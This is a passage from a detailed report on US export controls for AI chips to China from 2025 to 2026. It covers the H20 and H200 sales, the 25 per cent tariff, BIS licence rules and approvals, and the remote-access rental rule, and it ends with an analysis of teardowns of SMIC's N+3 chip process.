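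The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing might be using its security complaints to press for better chips. Chinese officials were reportedly asking Washington to relax the controls on HBM, a change that would have helped Huawei make its own accelerators. Beijing may equally have wanted to reserve demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Both aims would have led it to discourage purchases of the H20.

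### The October truce and the H200

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the broad controls on rare-earth exports it had announced three weeks earlier. The United States suspended a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25 per cent. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively" and that AMD and Intel would get similar terms, according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025).

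*Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis by the British research group BISI, argues that China's control of critical minerals pushed Washington to soften its position. The timing is consistent with this, but the clearest case of a direct exchange is the July deal over chip-design software and magnets. Washington presented the H200 decision as its own policy choice.

The H200, the H100's sibling, differs from the H20 mainly in arithmetic speed:

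| Measure | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,840 | 6.7 times |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.5 | 6.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 times |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 times |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | Equal |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the licence threshold of 4,800, and its memory bandwidth is more than three times the limit in the April letters. According to TechInformed, the Institute for Progress put the H200's performance at almost six times the H20's. That figure is fairly accurate for training, but for inference the gap depends on how many users the chip is serving. With the 70-billion-weight model, the H200 generates at most 68 tokens a second for one user, 20 per cent more than the H20. But the H200's total output rises until it serves about 200 users at once, when it reaches 6.7 times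 the H20's maximum.

TechInformed also called the H200 significantly more capable than any processor Washington had so far allowed into China, which is true only of the chips allowed after October 2023. Before then, Nvidia freely sold the H800 there, which had the same TPP. By late 2025 Nvidia offered much faster chips elsewhere, and the H200's TPP was about 28 per cent of the B300's.

### Collecting the 25 per cent

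The government chose to collect the new charge as an import tariff. H200s made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for a security review before going to China, and Nvidia owes the tariff when they enter the country. The tariff order of January 2026 applies to chips in two narrow performance bands. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) explains that one band covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, which includes the H200. The order exempts nearly every use inside the United States, so the tariff is likely to fall mainly on chips bound for China. BIS changed its licensing policy for the H200 the day after the order.

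A tariff has a firmer legal basis than an informal share of revenue. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court observed in February 2026 that this law authorises duties. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless considers the charge open to challenge in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A court could decide that it was a licence fee, since the chips enter the country only because BIS requires a review there. Routing them through the United States also strengthens the constitutional objection, because the chips now leave from an American state.

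Someone would still have to sue, and the chipmakers have little reason to, because the government might refuse the licences if a court struck down the charge. The Service thinks it uncertain who else would have the legal right to sue. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that many others could, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers whose orders are delayed. Two Nvidia shareholders did go to court in January 2026, but only to obtain company records.

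### Dependence or computing power

Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers would buy AI chips anyway, so American companies should supply them. Developers using Nvidia's chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software tools, which makes it difficult to switch to another supplier. If they have to use Huawei's chips, they improve Huawei's software instead, and Huawei could later sell its chips and software together abroad. Nvidia compared the danger to the loss of American leadership in 5G telephone networks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

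Opponents replied that China lacked computing power. DeepSeek's founder had said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Huawei's 910C, made from two of the dies described earlier, had over four times the H20's TPP, but the Institute for Progress expected Huawei's stockpiled parts to yield only about a million 910Cs. In August 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had failed to train its latest model on Huawei chips because of persistent technical problems. He wanted the government to limit China's total computing power, since China could accumulate a great deal of it by buying enough chips below any threshold.

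Both sides expected Chinese companies to buy American chips if they could, and the $16 billion of H20 orders supports that expectation. But the argument that sales keep China dependent holds only if the Chinese government lets those companies keep buying. Beijing was already pursuing technological self-reliance before the controls, and its discouragement of the H20 shows that it was prepared to accept a shortage for a time. American sales might slow the move to domestic chips, but Beijing can limit how dependent its companies become. Such limits also reduce the computing power that China gains from the sales, which weakens the argument against selling as well.

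A separate objection to the exports was that they left fewer chips for American buyers. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so new production for China displaces chips for other customers. Institute for Progress (2026) calculated that making an H200 for export displaces production of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, equal to 1.7 times the H200's processing performance. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American customers the first chance to buy. This objection was weaker for chips that Nvidia had already made, such as the H20s it wrote down in April, although by August Nvidia had sold about $650 million of those to a customer outside China.

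## 2026: a higher ceiling for chip sales and a new limit on rented computing

In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200, but the announcement had no legal force until BIS changed its licensing rules on 15 January 2026. Over the next ten months the United States approved far more chips than the Chinese government let in. Then in November BIS tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which is another way to get the same computing power.

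### The January rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the standard for reviewing licence applications but not the thresholds in entry 3A090. A data-centre chip still needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if it crosses the density thresholds of 2023. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

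The 21,000 figure is how powerful a chip can be before BIS will almost certainly refuse a licence application. It does not change which chips need a licence, so sending even one H200 to Shanghai without one is still illegal, as it was in 2023.

BIS had never before published a limit on a processor's memory bandwidth. The limits in the April 2025 letters were secret, and the memory figure that Intel reportedly gave its customers, 1,400 GB/s, was less than a quarter of the new one. The measure, "total DRAM bandwidth", adds up the bandwidth of every path between the processor and its working memory, whether HBM beside the chip or graphics memory elsewhere on the board. Any path that does not count towards the chip's link speed must count towards its memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot exclude memory traffic by relabelling the connection. Applicants must also report link speed and memory capacity,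 but BIS set no ceiling for either.

The table uses the TPP figures for the newer chips that the National Law Review (2026) calculated:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
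| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is 81 points, or 0.4 per cent, under the TPP limit. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit existing limits, but this time BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two products already on sale, the H200 and the MI325X, both of which it names in the rule.

Nvidia might still try to design a chip for the new limits. Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, both under the limits. But according to BIS's summary, the rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when it was published, which would exclude a new design. The regulations themselves do not repeat that condition, but they limit sales to China to a share of American sales, so a chip made only for China could not be sold there.

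### Conditions on the sales

The new standard covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would still presume denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where the 25 per cent tariff applies. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may come to no more than half of what the maker has shipped to American customers since the product's launch.
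- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from American customers.
- An independent laboratory, with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal, must test a sample from each shipment there and confirm the chip's specifications.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and describe its physical security. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, and such users may not reach them remotely.
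- If the buyer rents out computing power, it must disclose intended users from China and seven other countries, and it may not pass models trained on the chips to anyone it has not disclosed without BIS's permission.

In its explanation, BIS applied the 50 per cent cap to the number of chips, while the regulation applies it to their aggregate TPP. For a single product, both give the same limit. If American customers had received 1 million H200s, Nvidia could send China up to 500,000. But the cap depends only on American sales of the same product, not on the total computing power American companies buy, so it will almost stop growing once they have moved on to newer chips.

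The condition on foundry capacity looks harder to meet. Almost any new H200 made for China displaces another chip at TSMC, so a strict reading of the certification would largely limit Nvidia to selling chips it already had in stock. BIS still approved several hundred thousand chips in under four months, which suggests that either the makers had large stocks or BIS did not read the condition strictly.

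Chinese buyers had a chance to comment on the licence terms. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), published on 4 December, describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. Teter presented the companies' views to several government agencies at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. It is unclear whether the department accepted any edits. A spokesperson said that agencies had long discussed proposed conditions with applicants and that the final terms "protected national security".

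The laboratory test verifies only the chip, so screening its users depends on the paperwork. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. It is unclear from the report whether those chips came through the licensed channel, but the university is the kind of buyer that the screening has to catch.

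### Approvals and deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release the records on AI chips for China. By 11 May, companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent.

The approvals went mainly to China's large internet companies. The figures below combine those in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) with an additional one from Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*:

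| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Didi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Others | 283,088 |

According to the records, Nvidia received approval to export 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD received approval to export 75,000 each to a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. This suggests that BIS allowed each buyer up to 75,000 chips from each maker. The applications for Alibaba and its subsidiaries covered 948,950 chips, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), so about 8 per cent were approved.

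BIS was stricter about Chinese companies' sites abroad. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news summary, reports that the agency rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips to use in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The rejections fit the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China.

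Even so, the approvals were large. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times the three-year limit that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set for an ordinary country.

Critics focused on the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). According to HeadTopics, the Pentagon added three of the four only after the approvals. Its list restricts what the Pentagon may buy but does not ban exports; the Entity List is the relevant one for those. The listings are therefore weak evidence that BIS broke its own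 rules, but they show that two parts of the government judged the same companies very differently.

The released tables list all these approvals as "Approved, not shipped". In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any. In July, Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which limited imports to reduce dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies needed more computing power. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000, after Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

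In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation data-centre chips to China. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even at $12,000 each, roughly the price of the much weaker H20, that sum would buy only 200,000 chips. Earlier sales cannot explain much of the gap, because China accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or some came from other sellers, or the estimate of 600,000 is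 too high. The revenue figure is more reliable, since Nvidia reported it to investors, while the Hong Kong figure comes from unnamed sources.

Beijing was able to ration the chips even after Washington approved their sale. Licensed sales added much less to China's computing power in 2026 than the approvals suggest. They also did little to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, which had been the main argument for allowing them.

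### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one abroad. It sends its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and receives the results over the internet, so no chip enters China.

After the controls began, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. The National Law Review attributes this mainly to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably reached China illegally, but companies had less reason to smuggle them when they could rent the same computing power without apparent risk.

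BIS had given the industry reason to think that renting was legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress that would have given it authority over remote access.

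BIS announced the new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale treats this unusual attribution as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

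Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang gave information to China's security ministry. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang less than two weeks later, after Trump intervened.

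### The 12 million threshold

Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send restricted AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

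Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide:

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 |
| MI325X | 574 |
| B200 | 334 |
| B300 | 223 |

The 758 H100s would fill 95 standard servers and draw about 1 megawatt. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres ten times that size. DeepSeek's cluster of a few thousand H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, would have exceeded the new threshold several times over. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training scale that the Diffusion Rule singled out. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese customers enough computing power to run and adjust existing models and train small ones, but too little to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

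The threshold is set in TPP, so it does not distinguish between types of chip. A data centre using older chips would need more of them to reach 12 million TPP, but the threshold would still apply. A Chinese company can rent 200 B300s in Japan without triggering this control, though it has almost no chance of getting a licence to import one.

It is less clear whose computing power counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the total that a data centre provides to all its customers from the listed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the amount it provides to a single company. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, the data centre would need a licence under the first reading but not the second. BIS's summary refers to "companies" in the plural, which favours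 the first, stricter reading.

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS counts the computing power of "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system, even if the only link is digital. Unconnected sites run by separate operators do not count as linked, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five operators. That would work well for inference but poorly for training.

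The control also applies after a chip is sold. The definition of a transfer that let Chinese fabs move tools out of warehouses after the 2024 rules helps the government here. A data centre in Norway that has served only European customers would need a licence to rent 1,000 of its H100s to Alibaba, because doing so would change the chips' purpose, even though no chip would move. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

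The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are by obtaining its records of customer checks, including whether anyone in China indirectly owns or controls the customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide the records, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a seller could avoid the rule by not asking who the customers are.

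BIS also counts computing power that a customer from another country uses on behalf of a Chinese company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), this includes training models for Chinese companies or supplying models to them. That stops a Chinese developer from hiring a Singaporean contractor to train its model. The wording could reach much further, because a French AI developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells one Chinese company access to its chatbot is also "providing" a model to it. BIS has not made clear how much of the French company's computing power would then count.

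One of the rule's two large exceptions is for data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. This rule therefore still allows a Chinese company to rent American chips there, where the government can more easily watch what it does.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. Chinese companies with large foreign audiences run them on AI chips, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is the obvious beneficiary. The computing power must be used only for these systems, and whoever relies on the exemption must file a report with BIS. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so the exemption depends heavily on accurate reports.

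### Five countries and the foundries

The November rule also added a licence requirement for restricted AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies. BIS said these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only approved organisations.

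The exclusion lets American companies supply their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. These include every party to the sale and its ultimate parent, as well as the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For other buyers, BIS will weigh how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the United States. This gives the five governments a reason to act against smuggling. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

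Evidence of diversion was still emerging in December. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, a New York Times investigation (Zhao, Wee and colleagues, 2026), used corporate filings to trace nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Huang and her family. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. At the usual eight chips per server, the total is around 3,200 chips, over four times the rental threshold. Many of the filings date from before Trump allowed H200 sales. Such servers often pass through several distributors before they reach a user. Licences for five countries will make diversion harder but will not stop it, because a dishonest distributor can lie on an application or work from a country the licences don't cover.

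The changes for foundries may matter more to Chinese chip designers. Designers can no longer rely on the January 2025 attestation that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors if they or their parent companies are in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, a group that includes China and the five additions. Instead, they generally need to be on BIS's approved list or have "authorized" status, and Chinese companies cannot normally obtain either.

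Xiaomi's phone processor, with 19 billion transistors, passed easily under the old attestation. Under the new rule, TSMC would apparently have to treat the same chip as a restricted data-centre processor and apply for a licence, although nobody would use it to train a large model. BIS reasoned that the government needs oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Huawei obtained its dies from TSMC through another customer, which is some reason to trust designers' statements less. But the new rule also covers many harmless chips and affects countries friendly to the United States. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

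The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its caps, its control on model weights and its special authorisations for data centres. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule. The government no longer directly controls AI model weights, but the November rule indirectly limits where Chinese companies can train their own models.

### Was large-scale rental already illegal?

BIS claimed in the same document that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. That year's rule required a licence for AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips went elsewhere. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS wrote that this requirement had always covered sales in which a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power, as well as sales in which it received the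 chips. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

The old and new controls therefore overlap:

| Chinese customer's use of a foreign data centre | Half or less of its computing power | More than half |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP or less | No licence under either control | Licence under the 2023 control |
| More than 12 million TPP | Licence under the 2026 control | Licence under both |

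The 2023 control has no minimum size. On BIS's reading, a seller needs a licence to supply a data centre with just 100 H100s if a Chinese company will use 60 of them, though their total is far below 12 million TPP. The standard of review also seems to differ, since BIS promises case-by-case review under the new control, while the January rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' chips abroad. Keeping a Chinese customer's share below half may matter more to a seller than keeping the customer's computing power under the threshold.

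The wording gives BIS some support. "For" is broader than "to", and a data centre built to order for ByteDance is, in an ordinary sense, for ByteDance, whoever owns the building. BIS can also point out that its old advice covered renting out computing power, not the earlier export of the chips.

The case against BIS's claims about past rentals is stronger for companies that relied on what it had published. The 2023 requirement contains no 50 per cent test, and an exporter could not have known where the line was. BIS had advised that such services were outside its rules and had asked Congress for new powers, which makes little sense if it already had them. On 31 May 2026, it also told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing activity, provided they otherwise followed the regulations. Morrison Foerster call the claims "contestable", and the National Law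 Review treats them as a retroactive ban.

The argument matters less for future sales, because companies can now read the test and follow it, but it matters a great deal for data centres that Chinese customers already use. Suppliers to those data centres must decide whether to report sales they believed were legal, which could bring penalties, or stay silent and risk an investigation. A court might be reluctant to punish companies for missing an interpretation that BIS had not published, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

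The effect on Chinese companies will depend on how many licences BIS grants. On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, Caixin reported that Alibaba had lowered its short-term growth forecast for its cloud business because of chip controls. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects industry's main points to include the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, both of which BIS can amend after reading the comments.

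## 2025 to 2026: what teardowns show about SMIC's N+3 process

Huawei's Mate 80 phones, released in late 2025, used a new processor, the Kirin 9030. SMIC had published no roadmap naming the process used to make it, and observers had spent months guessing that it was a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights took the chip apart that December, and SemiAnalysis published its own teardown in June 2026. Both found that the chip was made with a new process, N+3, which packs transistors more densely than N+2 but less densely than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

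### How a teardown measures a process

Analysts separate the processor from the memory stacked on it and photograph the bare die to see how much area each block takes up. To see the transistors and wires, they cut out a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through and photograph it in a transmission electron microscope. They need slices in two directions because the wires in each of the lower layers run at right angles to those in the layer below.

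The features repeat at regular intervals, so analysts can calculate their spacing by dividing an image's known width by the number of repeats across it. An image 562.5 nm wide holds about 17 of N+3's finest wires, and averaging over them removes much of the error in locating any one edge.

Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits placed side by side in rows. The height of a row is the cell height. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, where a gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, and each wiring layer has its own.

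Engineers usually combine cell height and gate pitch into a density with a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel promoted as an alternative to node names. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, rejected the simpler method of dividing a chip's transistor count by its area, because the answer depends on how much on-chip memory the designer wanted and how fast the chip had to run. His formula averages two common cells:

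density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop / its area)

A NAND gate is one of the simplest logic circuits and has 4 transistors. A scan flip-flop, which stores one bit, has about 32. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* treats the NAND gate as 3 gate pitches wide and the flip-flop as 19.

N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, so one gate pitch of a row covers 12,996 square nanometres. The NAND gate covers 3 times that area and the flip-flop 19 times, which gives densities of 102.6 million transistors per square millimetre for the NAND gate and 129.6 million for the flip-flop. The weighted average is 113.4 million.

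The table applies the same method to other processes. The dimensions for 18A, Intel's newest process, come from Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025).

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Finest wire pitch (nm) | Density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 57 | 240 | 40 | 90.6 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 40 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113.4 |
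| TSMC N5 | 51 | 210 | 28 | 137.6 |
| Intel 18A, densest cells | 50 | 160 | 32 | 184.2 |

N7 and N6 have the same gate pitch and cell height. N6 is denser only because each cell on N7 needs one more gate pitch to separate it electrically from its neighbour. Density estimates therefore depend partly on cell widths, which analysts usually assume. If SMIC's flip-flop were 20 gate pitches wide instead of 19, N+3's density would be 110.8 million transistors per square millimetre.

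### What the two firms found

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm technology, "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5 nm processes. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy called it a "scaled extension" of N+2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*. The firm's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* explains that it has since reconstructed the chip's full set of masks. TechInsights sells the measurements and has published only its general conclusions.

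The published numbers therefore come from Ahmad and Wagner at SemiAnalysis. For comparison, they also cut up the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. N6 is a fair match because it is also a refined 7 nm process, although TSMC can use EUV machines for it.

From N+2 to N+3, SMIC cut the gate pitch from 63 to 57 nm and the cell height from 252 to 228 nm, so the same cell covers 18 per cent less area. The Kirin 9030's mid-sized processor cores are about 22 per cent smaller than the very similar ones in the Kirin 9020, its N+2 predecessor. Better layout probably explains the reduction beyond 18 per cent. Huawei used the space saved for more cores and larger caches, so the whole die stayed at about 140 square millimetres.

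SMIC also saved space on N+3 by putting the electrical contact for each gate directly above the transistor, which allows a shorter cell. On N6, TSMC puts the contact off to the side. Both processes have two fins per transistor, compared with three or four in the first processes with fins.

The wires show how close SMIC is to the limits of DUV. One exposure can print lines about 76 nm apart at best, and doubling that pattern gives 38 nm, which is exactly the pitch of N+3's second wiring layer. The lowest layer, called M0, has a pitch of 32.5 nm. Double patterning would have to start from lines 65 nm apart, which is too fine for one exposure, so SMIC must use self-aligned quadruple patterning, starting from lines 130 nm apart. N6's finest wires need only double patterning. Quadrupling tends to leave slightly uneven lines, and Ahmad and Wagner found that the M0 wires alternate between 21.5 and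 24 nm wide.

They inferred that the fins were also made by quadrupling, because a single starting pattern with a pitch of 128 nm explains the fins in both the processor cores and the on-chip memory, which should share the same starting grid. A pattern with two different spacings could also have produced the gaps between fins in the cores, but it would be unusual.

Ahmad and Wagner examined only a few slices, and their measurements of the N6 comparison chip suggest how large the error could be. On one N6 wiring layer they measured a pitch of 43 nm, where about 40 nm is normal, probably because the wires there were sparse. An error of that size in N+3's cell height could erase its 5 per cent density advantage over N6. But they measured the same 228 nm cell height in all three types of processor core, which makes a large error unlikely. The evidence shows that N+3 and N6 are about equally dense,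 but it isn't precise enough to rank them.

The two firms also compete for the same customers, and SemiAnalysis used its article to advertise its new teardown lab and to criticise TechInsights for underinvesting. Their rivalry makes their agreement that N+3 is an improved 7 nm process somewhat more credible.

### Finer wires than Intel's

N+3's M0 pitch of 32.5 nm is smaller than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, Intel's first processor on 18A. Ahmad and Wagner lead with this comparison but then call it cherry-picked. One reason is that 18A allows a 32 nm pitch. Intel used a looser one in Panther Lake because that chip relies heavily on larger, faster cells.

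More importantly, M0 only connects transistors within a cell. How much logic fits on a chip depends on the size of the cells and on the layers above, which connect cells to each other. N+3 has narrower M0 wires than Intel's 18A, but its cells take up 12,996 square nanometres per gate pitch, compared with 8,000 for Intel's densest 18A cells and 9,000 for its faster ones.

Intel can use wider wires because it moved the power supply to the back of the chip, leaving the front for signals. On N+3, power runs through M0 alongside the signals, in strips 55 nm wide that take up about a quarter of the height of each cell. Intel also prints its lowest three wiring layers with one EUV exposure each, while SMIC needs quadruple patterning for M0 and double patterning for the next two. SMIC's finer pitch is therefore partly a sign of difficulty. SMIC had to reduce the M0 pitch to shrink the cell at all,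 and doing so required extra masks and tighter alignment.

Intel's 18A transistors also control current better, because the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, while in a fin transistor it covers only three sides. Pitch measurements don't reflect this advantage.

### What density leaves out

Density does not measure how fast transistors switch or how much power they need. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20 per cent faster at integer arithmetic. Apple's core therefore does about 5.4 times as much integer arithmetic for the same energy.

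Not all of that gap comes from SMIC, because Apple uses much newer TSMC processes than N6 and its core designs are better than Huawei's. A closer comparison is Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop chip that TSMC made on its 5 nm process, one generation beyond N6. Its fast core draws about the same 4.5 watts as Huawei's and is 57 per cent faster. It does 35 per cent more work per clock cycle, and the rest of the lead comes from a clock speed about 16 per cent higher. A denser process helps raise work per cycle by giving the designer more transistors, but work per cycle depends mostly on design, so the process explains only part of the M1's lead.

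Between N+2 and N+3, Huawei's smallest cores became 45 per cent more efficient at integer work, but its mid-sized cores became 7 per cent less efficient because their power use rose faster than their speed. Neither type could hold its rated top speed, which suggests that heat, power or stability limited them.

One reason may be that Ahmad and Wagner found only one kind of logic cell in the chip, a dense one with two fins per transistor. TSMC also offers faster cells with three fins, which carry more current but take up more room. On TSMC's 5 nm process, those faster cells have a density of 92.3 million transistors per square millimeter, according to Angstronomics. By the formula, SMIC's N+3 is therefore denser than the version of TSMC's 5 nm process that designers choose for speed.

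The formula also leaves out on-chip memory, which Bohr recommended reporting separately. Ahmad and Wagner measured an eight-transistor memory cell on N+3 and estimated from it that the more common six-transistor cell would cover about 0.026 square micrometres, slightly less than on N6. Intel's 18A cell covers 0.021. Memory cells shrank by almost a fifth from N+2, partly because N+2's had been unusually large.

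### Why the same process is "7 nm", "6 nm" and "5 nm-class"

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis both place N+3 in the 7 nm family because SMIC developed it from N+2. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* compares it to TSMC's N7, but this understates its density, since N+3 is 25 per cent denser than N7.

The "6 nm" label describes N+3's density, which roughly matches that of TSMC's N6. It is consistent with the "7 nm" label because N6 is a version of TSMC's 7 nm process.

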